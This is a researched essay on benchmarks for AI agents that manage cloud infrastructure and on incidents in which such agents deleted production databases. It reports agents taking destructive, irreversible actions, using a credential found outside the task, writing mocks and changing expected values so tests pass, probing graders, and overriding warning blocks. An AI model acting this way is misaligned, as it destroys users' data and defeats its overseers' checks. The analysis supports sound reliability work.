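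Developers who train models to write infrastructure code reward what they can check quickly. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) describes TerraFormer, a fairly small model for writing Terraform code that can beat models 50 times its size on correctness and security rules. It was trained with rewards from an automatic checker that covers only compliance with policies.

TerraFormer uses a training method called GRPO, which generates several answers to one task and makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that score above the group's average. Suppose the task is to encrypt the shop's orders database. One answer adds the line `storage_encrypted = true`, which would replace the database with an empty one. Another restores an encrypted copy from a snapshot. If the checker tests only for encryption, both answers get the same score, and the model does not learn to prefer the one that keeps the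 orders.

A weak test also distorts the grade. Let *g* be the share of an agent's changes that are right, and *f* the share of wrong changes that the test passes anyway. If the test passes every right change, the agent's score is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *f*

Suppose half of an agent's changes are right, and a test passes all of those. If the test also passes 10% of the wrong changes, the agent scores 55%, close to the true 50%. If it passes 80% of them, the agent scores 90%. An agent using the results as feedback would learn about nine out of ten wrong changes from the stricter test, but only two out of ten from the weaker one.

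### The view that cloud tasks are easier to check

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) argues that cloud management suits agents well because the tasks are structured and repetitive, providers publish extensive documentation, and agents can use APIs instead of clicking through web pages. It also describes the outcome as easier to validate than that of ordinary programming, where developers need many test cases to cover the different paths through a program.

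This is partly right, because the postage function must give the right price for every weight and address, while a request for three servers behind a load balancer has one result, which a few read-only API calls can confirm. But those calls can confirm it only after the provider has made the change, and they cover only what the checker thinks to check. After the encryption change, they would show only that the database was encrypted and had the right name and size.

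Researchers also disagree about the quality of the feedback. Yang and colleagues found that return codes and error logs gave their agents more information than error messages in a web console. Li and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, call provider errors late feedback. By the time a request fails, the agent has to guess whether the cause was outdated information, a hidden dependency, a full quota or somebody else's unfinished change. Both descriptions can be right, because a misspelt setting usually produces a clear error, while a conflict with another team often doesn't.

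Yang and colleagues also ran a small trial on Azure with four simple agents, each using a different interface to manage virtual machines. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Interface | Creating machines | Updating machines | Monitoring machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform code | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| Command line | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Python library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Web console | 33% | 67% | 100% |

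These figures are out of date because the models were from the GPT-4 generation. The explanation for the Terraform agent's poor updates is probably out of date too. Terraform's record of the existing machines was too long for the model to read at once, and the researchers expected models that could take in more text to do better.

In one update task, the agents had to turn an ordinary machine into a "spot" machine, a cheaper kind that Azure can take back at short notice. This requires replacing the machine. The three agents without Terraform tried to save an image of the old machine first and failed at that step. The Terraform agent did better because it only had to edit one setting, and Terraform handled the deletion and re-creation. But editing the setting doesn't save an image, so a grader that checks only the new machine's type would favour this method even though it is more likely to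 lose data.

### Deploying to an empty account

The most direct way to grade infrastructure code is to deploy it. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this with the benchmark DPIaC-Eval, which gives a model plain-language descriptions of 153 systems and has it write a CloudFormation file for each. The benchmark checks each file's format, then its settings, and then deploys it to AWS. Of the files that passed both checks, 42.7% failed to deploy.

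The six models, from 2024 and early 2025, deployed between 21% and 30% of the systems on the first attempt. When the researchers gave them the error messages and let them try again, success rates rose to between 55% and 92% within ten attempts. When they also got hints from a cloud engineer, all six got above 90% within 25 attempts.

These retries made the files deployable, but the files often still didn't match what the user had asked for. An expert listed the required resources and settings for 51 of the tasks, and on average only 25.2% of the models' final files contained everything on the list. Among deployable files to which any of the scanner's security rules applied, only 8.4% passed all the rules that applied.

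The AWS account had default quotas and no existing resources, and the researchers emptied it after each test so that one test couldn't affect the next. The most common error was a missing value for something like a network, a subnet or a login key. The models had apparently assumed that these already existed and left a blank for the user to fill in. That assumption is reasonable, but it led to errors here because the account was empty. The engineer's hint was to create them in the file instead. In an established company, an agent that followed this advice would build a second network beside the one that all the other systems use.

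Zhang and colleagues chose CloudFormation because deleting a stack removes everything in it, while a failed Terraform deployment can leave resources that someone has to clean up by hand. They suggest this is why IaC-Eval, an earlier Terraform benchmark, deploys nothing.

### Grading without a deployment

IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark, has 458 tasks. Its grader checks the model's Terraform code, then compares the planned infrastructure with a policy, a short program that expresses what the user wanted. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 19% of the tasks, compared with 87% on a benchmark of short Python programs.

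Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of that gap. *IaC Generation with LLMs* reports that only 59% of IaC-Eval's own reference solutions produced a valid plan when run. It also corrected 117 of the 458 policies, which contained errors or rejected valid solutions that differed from the reference. A grader with these flaws can mark a good answer wrong, and a model trained with it would learn to avoid that answer.

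With these corrections, and with the emulator LocalStack in place of AWS, GPT-4o solved 27.1% of the tasks. Adding relevant documentation to the prompt raised this to as much as 62.6%. Documentation helped because nearly all the technical errors broke Terraform's published rules, such as by using a setting that does not exist. The tasks started with no existing infrastructure, so the models never had to work out how a change would affect an older system.

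Jouini updated 186 of the tasks and graded the models' answers with Terraform's validation command, a plan and a policy check, without applying anything. GPT-5.4 solved 62.4% on its first try with no documentation. The older GPT-4o solved 70.4% when it could look up documentation, and 84.4% when it could also retry up to three times after seeing the errors reported by the checks. The table shows where GPT-4o's remaining failures occurred.

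| Check that failed | One attempt | With retries | With retries and the policy's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Plan | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Policy | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Total, out of 186 | 55 | 29 | 13 |

Policy failures rose with retries because more of the code now reached the policy check. Most of those failures disappeared when Jouini showed the model the policy's text. The model could already write the code, but the task description had left out some of the grader's requirements. An engineer who asks an agent to encrypt a database may likewise not think to add that the orders stored in it must be kept.

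Jouini also used the checkers to improve an agent's instructions. A stronger model read the errors from 80 trial runs and rewrote the instructions for a small model, whose score rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. The new instructions included rules about password length, the spelling of a database engine's name and a resource that requires a second one, all of which are visible in the code. The process could not have produced a rule about taking a snapshot before a change, because no checker would have reported a missing snapshot.

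Most everyday work is changing existing code, and *SWE-InfraBench* comes closer to this with 100 edits to existing CDK projects. Its unit tests check only the generated CloudFormation files and deploy nothing to a cloud or an emulator. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, completed 34% of the edits on its first attempt and 64% on a second attempt after seeing the full test output. According to the paper, this output often contains the expected values, so a model can copy an answer without understanding the problem.

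They also caution that code that passes may be misconfigured or insecure once deployed. The projects start with code but no deployed resources, so an edit that would update a database can get the same mark as one that would replace it.

Good tasks of this kind are slow to produce. The team had to write the tests itself, and an engineer could finish about five tasks a day even with help from language models. At that pace, 10,000 training tasks would take one engineer about eight years.

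### Systems that have to run

Newer benchmarks check whether a system works after the agent has built it. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from mid-2026 on 136 tasks that involved packaging small applications and running them with Docker, a container tool, or with Kubernetes. The grader discards whatever the agent has running, rebuilds the system from its files in a fresh local sandbox, and tests whether it starts, responds correctly and meets the specification.

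The models solved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks. The most common failure, in 110 of 313 cases, was that the system built successfully but its services did not start and stay ready. A check of the files alone could easily have missed this.

On average, the models solved 82% of the repair tasks but only 51% of those that started from scratch. The repair tasks involve correcting broken configuration files, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that agents are good with existing systems. The tests run on a rebuilt system that keeps no data or changes from the one the agent worked on, so an agent that wiped a database while looking for the fault could still get full marks.

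Ding and colleagues found that their early task descriptions contained 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks tested for, and a simple program solved the pilot tasks by copying them. They removed the values and now reject any task that such a program can solve.

The published scores already understate what models can do. In a separate trial on 12 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 11, and the researchers traced its one failure to an incomplete task description. Human direction still helps. A junior engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23 of 25 tasks, compared with 18 for the model alone, though the engineer also had a more capable agent program.

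### Stopping too early

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on setting up the software from 51 research projects. Each attempt began on a new virtual machine in Google Cloud, and a hidden program then ran a short version of an experiment from the project's paper. The agents only installed software on that machine and did not manage any cloud resources. Success rates ranged from 7.8% for GPT-5.4-Mini to 51.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

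In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own before finishing the task. It had often run a test first, but the test was easier than the task or checked something else. For example, one project contains a method for adapting language models. The hidden program trains a model for three steps and checks for a file that one part of the method produces. An agent that only checks whether the project's library loads has not tested that part.

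When an agent stops too early on a benchmark task, it loses a mark because a hidden program checks its work against the right answer. Production has no such program, so the agent's own check may be the last one before users find the fault.

### Mocks that agents write

When the real service is slow or unavailable, an agent can write a mock and test against that. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, cite an analysis of 1.2 million commits in which coding agents added mocks more often than human developers did. To evaluate such mocks, they removed the existing ones from 165 sets of tests for Java and Python programs and had models and agents write new ones. The agents could not see the real dependency's code, much as a cloud customer cannot see the provider's code.

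Nearly all the tests the agents delivered ran and passed. The researchers then compared the agents' mocks with the originals, including the stubs, which set a mock's answers to particular calls. The table shows results on the Python programs for the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, first alone and then in an agent program called mini-SWE-agent.

| | Tests that passed | Original stubs reproduced |
|---|---|---|
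| Model alone | 86.5% | 63.0% |
| Model as an agent | 96.0% | 44.2% |

The agent could run its tests and fix whatever made them fail, but a mock can give an unrealistic answer without making a test fail. Ning and colleagues use the example of a payment program that retries when the bank does not respond. A good mock times out once and then approves the payment. If an agent writes a mock that approves the payment immediately, and changes the expected number of calls to match, the test passes without running the retry.

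Giving agents more time increased the share of tests that ran, up to a point, but did not make the mocks more faithful. In Java, however, the agents' stubs matched the originals slightly better than those of the average model working alone. A stub can differ from the original and still be realistic, so the stubs outside the 44.2% were not necessarily wrong. The programs were ordinary applications, and the study did not test mocks of cloud providers.

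### Repairing a system that is already running

Few benchmarks give an agent a running system with data or services it could damage. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides 12 such systems on containers, virtual machines and physical servers. The agent has full administrator rights and must recover from a crash, repair storage or correct settings that have drifted. The grader checks whether the service works again and, depending on the task, may also check whether the repair survives a restart, existing data is intact and the agent has cleaned up.

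The researchers tested 18 combinations of agent program and model. The best one completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Over all combinations, the pass rates depended heavily on the type of check:

- 91.5% for checks that the system worked again
- 80.9% for checks that the repair would last
- 38.9% for checks that the agent had cleaned up

Not every task includes all three types, so the figures for each type cover different sets of repairs. Even so, the agents would have looked much better on a benchmark that used only the first type.

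Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the agents' commands for dangerous behaviour. It flagged 27 of 16,511, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the grader. That is fewer than two per thousand commands, but a single task can take dozens of commands. The experiment scheduled 648 attempts, so there was about one flagged command for every 24 attempts. At that rate, a team that gave an agent five such tasks a day would see one roughly every week. A flagged command warrants a closer look, but it may not have done any damage.

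InfraBench does not yet include managed cloud services, and nobody else uses its systems while the agent works. A planned expansion to between 40 and 60 tasks would include some on the Kubernetes services of AWS and Azure.

### What a high score says about a live system

The table shows what each benchmark measures and the best score without feedback from the grader. The scores are not comparable across benchmarks because the tasks and models differ.

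| Benchmark | What decided success | Existing state | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIaC-Eval | Deployment to AWS | None | 30.2% |
| IaC-Eval, extended | Terraform checks with an emulator, then a policy | None | 62.6% |
| IaC-Eval v2 | Validation, plan and policy | None | 70.4% |
| *SWE-InfraBench* | Unit tests on generated files | Code only | 34% |
| FDE-Bench | Checks on a system rebuilt locally | Configuration files and code only | 75.0% |
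| DeployBench | An experiment on a new cloud machine | None | 51.0% |
| InfraBench | Checks on running machines, without managed cloud services | Yes, prepared by the researchers | 77.8% |

High scores on these benchmarks are good evidence that an agent can write valid infrastructure code, get a new system running and fix errors that a checker reports. These skills cover much of the work of building something new in an empty account.

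The benchmarks provide much less evidence about how well agents change a system that people already use. In the formula *s′* = *P*(*d*, *s*, *e*, *t*), most of them start with an empty *s*, and all of them lack *e* because nobody else is making changes. An agent that answers every request for encryption by adding one line could do well on DPIaC-Eval, because there is never an older database that the change would replace. When there is one, a capable agent might read the plan, notice the replacement and take a snapshot first. Most of these benchmarks would give both agents the same score, and that will remain true as models improve.

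Realistic starting states would help, but rare and severe faults would still be hard to measure. An agent that destroys data in 1% of its tasks would have about a one-in-four chance of destroying none in 136 independent tasks, the number in FDE-Bench (0.99<sup>136</sup> ≈ 0.25). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 tasks without such a fault. One engineer writing five tasks a day would need 600 working days. Repeating a smaller set would take less work, but it would mostly put the agent in the same situations again.

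## Cases in which AI agents damaged infrastructure

Benchmarks are too small to measure rare, severe faults, so much of the evidence about such faults comes from accidents. In each of three accidents in 2026, an agent destroyed a production database, and the people affected or the companies involved have described it. In a fourth accident, in December 2025, an agent's change interrupted an AWS service, though Amazon disputes that AI was the cause.

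### The wrong Terraform record at DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the infrastructure of the club's course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. The club's founder, Grigorev (2026), gives an hour-by-hour account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He added details in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

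Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. Claude Code advised him to create a separate Terraform project for the site, but he used the course platform's project because sharing a network would save $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed laptops, and Terraform's record of the existing infrastructure was still on the old one. Claude Code could run commands without asking for permission.

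1. The agent ran a plan. Without the record, Terraform treated all the existing infrastructure as missing and proposed about a hundred new resources, where Grigorev expected five or six. The agent started the apply while he was still wondering why. He stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him the list first. It began removing them through AWS's command-line tool.
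3. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, which replaced the new record with the one for production. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the record, as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. It deleted the production database, network, servers and load balancers.

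Terraform worked correctly throughout. It planned from an empty record in the first step and from production's record, which Grigorev believed listed only the duplicates, in the last. Fortune (2026) gives the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, but that mistake alone produced only duplicates, and the deletion also required the swapped record.

RDS deleted the automated backups along with the database, which Grigorev had not known it would do. To open a technical support case, he had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows.

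Grigorev tested each new version of his application in a development environment before promoting it to production by hand. His Terraform commands had no test stage, and one record covered both environments. A trial in an empty account would have passed, because the record there would have listed only the trial's own resources. The list of deletions that Terraform prepares before a destroy would have revealed the fault, but the agent ran Terraform with automatic approval, so nobody had to read the list.

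### The deleted volume at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later.

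The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login credentials did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database's files. To do this it needed an API token, a key that authorises requests to the provider, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway the command `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier, and the deletion took nine seconds.

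When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether production used the same volume. This is the only direct evidence of what the agent assumed, and it is weak because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what led to its action. In July 2025, after an agent from the company Replit wiped his database, a user told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion, because it was wrong.

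Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane says nobody could limit a Railway token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but this token had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since none of the tokens he lists is restricted to managing domains. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented this deletion. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, contradicts both of them by saying the agent used an AWS key.

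They also differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters, and that the API call had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane wrote before the recovery, so he described what PocketOS could reach then. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports the recovery but also quotes Crane's earlier statement that three months of reservations were gone, without explaining the difference.

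Railway gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made in its dashboard, but the same deletion made through its API took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the delay to API deletions.

Cursor's agent wrote no infrastructure code and made no plan, so no test ran before its change reached production. Railway's chief executive told Crane that the deletion should have been impossible and that the company had tests for such behaviour. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, which holds deletions for a person to review. Cursor's agent bypassed that review by calling the API directly.

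Looking up the volume's identifier before running the command could have shown which environment the volume belonged to, much as a lookup would have exposed the wrong identifiers in Atlassian's deletion script. Testing the command on a disposable volume would not have revealed this, because the test would have shown only that the command deletes volumes.

### A comparison that emptied a database

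On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped the production database of a developer's personal website, according to a single Reddit user's report. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) summarises the report, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives more detail.

The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. He connected the agent directly to the production database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure and content on its own.

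The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in Prisma, which is a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. The command compares two versions of the structure and can use a "shadow database", a scratch copy in which Prisma replays all earlier migrations. The agent gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. In this case, it wiped the production database and began rebuilding the tables from outdated migration files. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared because the old files did not include them. A few minutes later, the agent told the developer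 that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. He recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Prisma's comparison has to write to a database, unlike a Terraform plan, and that step caused the damage. An instruction to do a dry run first would not have helped.

Madden, writing on Prisma's website, calls losses of this kind failures of the tool, not the agent. He was also promoting Prisma 8, which has no shadow database. But Prisma warns in its documentation that using the same address for the main and shadow databases might delete all the data.

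A trial in a test environment with a real scratch database would have succeeded without revealing the wrong address for production. A check that the two addresses differed would have caught the error, but nothing enforced one, and the agent had direct access to production.

### Kiro and the interruption at AWS

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and sells to customers. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that shows customers their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the system was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers did not ask for approval.

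Amazon responded that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in a single region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. AWS told The Decoder that the region was in mainland China. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

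Amazon does not deny in its public statement that Kiro deleted the environment, so the dispute is mostly about what counts as the cause. Deleting the environment was a bad decision, and the permissions determined how much damage such a decision could do. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have made the same decision, but this does not show that an engineer would have made it.

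The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, some of them sceptical of Amazon's push for AI tools. Amazon has its own reason to reject the newspaper's explanation, as GeekWire points out, because it sells such tools. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production. According to The Decoder, this is hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error, although peer review also guards against human mistakes.

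Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the newspaper that an earlier outage had involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the newspaper also reports that Amazon attributed both incidents to user error and said the second did not affect a service customers use. So a second incident seems to have happened, and the disagreement is about whether it affected AWS.

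Neither side has said whether anyone tested the change in another environment or saw a plan beforehand. A test in staging might well have passed, because deleting and recreating an environment with no users doesn't interrupt anyone.

### Which causes were present

| Cause | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Opus 5 case | Kiro case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recorded state | Yes, first empty and then production's | No | Partly, outdated migration files | Not reported |
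| Environments confused | Yes, production and duplicates | Yes, production and staging | Yes, production and a scratch database | Not reported |
| Provider or tool behaviour unknown to the user | Yes, RDS deleted the backups too | Yes, the API deleted at once | Probably, Prisma wipes the shadow database | Not reported |
| Wide permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irreversible deletion | Only AWS could reverse it | Only Railway could reverse it | Partly | No data loss reported |

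All three database losses involved a mistake about which system a command would affect. Madden mentions another case, in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed at production. He adds that when a warning blocks such a command, the error message often includes the option that overrides the block. An agent that treats error messages as feedback may then use that option.

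Documentation from AWS, Railway or Prisma described the behaviour that turned each mistake into a loss, so the people involved could have learned of it without an experiment, and better emulators would have made little difference. A read-only check of production would probably have caught the faults, which a trial in a separate environment would have missed. These losses are therefore stronger evidence that checks were missing than that the changes were impossible to check.

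PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got their data back because the provider had kept copies that the customer could not see. Such copies don't cover every deletion. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted tables from inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that Railway's safeguards apply only when someone deletes a whole volume. RDS's automated backups, by contrast, protect against deletions inside a database but not, by default, against deletion of the whole database instance.

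Wide permissions appear in every column, as they would in almost any collection of such accidents, because an agent can damage production only if it has permission to change it. To estimate how dangerous wide permissions are, researchers would also need to know how many agents have them and do no damage.

### The missing base rate

These cases prove that agents can destroy production systems, but not how often they do. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, so it benefits if agents look dangerous. A count of accidents also doesn't give an accident rate without the number of changes that agents made.

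If those 188 accidents came from a million changes, the rate would be about one in 5,300, and a company whose agents made 50 changes a day could expect an accident roughly every three and a half months. If they came from a billion changes, the rate would be one in 5.3 million, and the same company could expect one about every 290 years.

Public cases also overrepresent dramatic failures, because news outlets do not report routine successes such as an agent correctly adding a label to a server. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026), for example, covers an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

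People make the same mistakes with far less publicity. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes deleted the wrong one with the same `volumeDelete` command. The customer's forum post, *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), does not mention AI. A Railway employee wrote the only reply, explaining that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

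Suppose people and agents make the same number of changes and accidentally delete production databases equally often. If the press reports half of the agents' accidents but only one in 50 of the people's, readers will see 25 accidents by agents for every one by a person.

Underreporting can also make accidents look rarer than they are. The Kiro interruption became public only when employees spoke to a newspaper two months later, and other companies may have had similar incidents that nobody reported. Most of the detailed cases here involve Anthropic's models, possibly because many developers use them. In the forum post *Critical Bug Report*, a user describes losing a whole Supabase database while using Google's Antigravity tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

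Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its statement is relevant because it can observe many changes by both engineers and agents, but the newspaper's report includes no figures to support the claim.

A fair comparison would also need similar tasks and permissions. Agents might look safer than engineers because they get easier work, or more dangerous because small projects give them full access and no reviewer. Rootly's interview suggests that an agent can also introduce its own mistakes. Grigorev does not blame Claude, but he says that working by hand, he would never have unpacked production's record into that folder and then run a destroy.

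Even providers may find it hard to count agents' changes. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a deployment script. An agent that uses an engineer's token can appear in the provider's logs as the engineer.

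## When an agent can be trusted to change infrastructure

Nobody knows how often agents damage infrastructure, so a company has to use other evidence to decide how much freedom to give them. Often it has an agent's good record on application code. There is a simple argument against relying on that record:

1. Confidence in a coding agent's work rests largely on tests.
2. Tests reveal less about infrastructure changes than about application code.
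3. Some faulty infrastructure changes do wide or irreversible damage.
4. A good record on application code therefore does not justify equal freedom over infrastructure.

The argument is only about whether a track record in one kind of work predicts performance in another. It could be sound even if agents made fewer mistakes than engineers.

### How much confidence comes from tests

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that people can run code and see whether it works, which makes it easier to trust an agent and catch its mistakes. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge whether coding agents' changes solved their assigned problems. When the models also received the official test results, five got better at both catching bad changes and accepting good ones, and two judged all 122 cases correctly.

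Tests that the agent writes itself are weaker evidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages. Even when an agent's own checks covered every stated requirement, its code passed the hidden tests only 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Those systems came from 26 fields, though, and many fields have nothing like a unit test. The claim about tests is most plausible for programming, where someone other than the agent has often already written the tests.

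### What a passed test leaves open

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe a passed test as

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

*P* is the program or configuration, *R* the written requirements, *M* the tester's model of the environment, and *E* the procedure that judges the result. A pass can mislead if *R* leaves out something people want, or if *M* leaves out something about the real world. The encryption change has both problems. Nobody wrote down that the orders must survive, and the test account contains no orders, so the test can't reveal their loss.

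A tester can rule out both for a small, closed problem. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the requirement for each is plain arithmetic. The postage function comes fairly close to this. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can prove *M* complete for a system in a changing world, because a more detailed model may still omit something.

This argument also applies to most application code, so infrastructure differs in degree. Some infrastructure changes are less risky than some application changes, so an agent with a good record might deserve more freedom to build an empty network than to restructure a large production table.

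### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's study, the largest source of data on this, analysed 998,481 tool calls by agents using its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, and 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would take about four irreversible actions a day. Most would presumably be intended, since one of Anthropic's examples is sending an email to a customer. The rate is uncertain because Claude classified the actions and often couldn't tell whether they were real or simulated. The sample also covers all kinds of work, so the rate for infrastructure could be much higher or lower.

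Agents seem to do less than their tools allow. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for tools whose effects nobody can reliably undo. They put 115 in R4, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. But these ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 of the ratings and rated 67 tools as harder to reverse.

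Agents are also increasingly using tools that change things, rather than only read or analyse them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked public agent tools and estimated their use from downloads. The share of use that went to tools for changing things rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

Users often cannot undo the harm an agent causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The damage was permanent in 40% of the reports that showed whether the user could recover. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed quickly.

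### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has made *n* infrastructure changes without a failure. If every change has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

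The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

| Changes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 6 days |
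| 300 | 1% | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 days |

Even 0.1% can be too high for changes that could destroy the only copy of the shop's orders.

Some official advice relies on much shorter records. Microsoft's *run modes*, a guide to an agent that repairs faults in Azure systems, suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. The customer can then let the agent act alone on the kinds of problem where they consistently approved its proposals. A problem that occurs twice a day produces 56 approvals in four weeks, which gives an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate. A problem that occurs once a week produces only four, and the exact formula then allows a failure rate of up to 53%. An approval is also weaker evidence than a repair that worked, because it shows only that somebody agreed with the proposal.

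The guide gives the agent freedom for one kind of problem at a time, which is more careful than trusting it with everything. Microsoft also makes approval the default and recommends keeping it for production systems.

### Counting what the team already knows

The 3/*n* rule uses only the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should also use the other information they have, because deliberately cautious estimates can lead to bad decisions later.

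A simple way to do this is to count earlier knowledge as extra clean changes. If a team counts what it knows about an agent as 240 clean changes, then 60 real ones bring the total to 300 and the bound to 1%. The agent's record on application changes can count too. If application and infrastructure changes failed for the same reasons, 3,000 clean application changes would count as 3,000 clean infrastructure changes. If the team thinks each application change should count as only a hundredth of an infrastructure change, the record adds 30 to the 60 real changes, and the bound is 3/90, or about 3.3%.

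An agent's record with application code has some value, but how much is a guess. It should count for more where the faults are similar, such as misspelt settings, and for very little where they depend on drift or on what a database contains.

### Why infrastructure changes are not independent trials

The rule also assumes that all the changes are alike. Suppose 2,990 of an agent's 3,000 clean changes edited labels and the other ten replaced databases. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for all the changes together, but 26% for database replacements alone, because there were only ten of them.

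An agent's record in a single account may also not reveal conditions that persist in other accounts. Suppose one account in 20 has a leftover setting that makes the agent's network changes fail. An agent that works in only one account has a 95% chance of a clean record there, whether it makes 60 changes or 3,000. It would have to succeed in about 60 different accounts to show that at most 5% of accounts have such a setting.

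The provider can change too. A new default in a Terraform plug-in affects every later plan, but the agent's track record was collected before that change. The same is true when the developer replaces the agent's language model.

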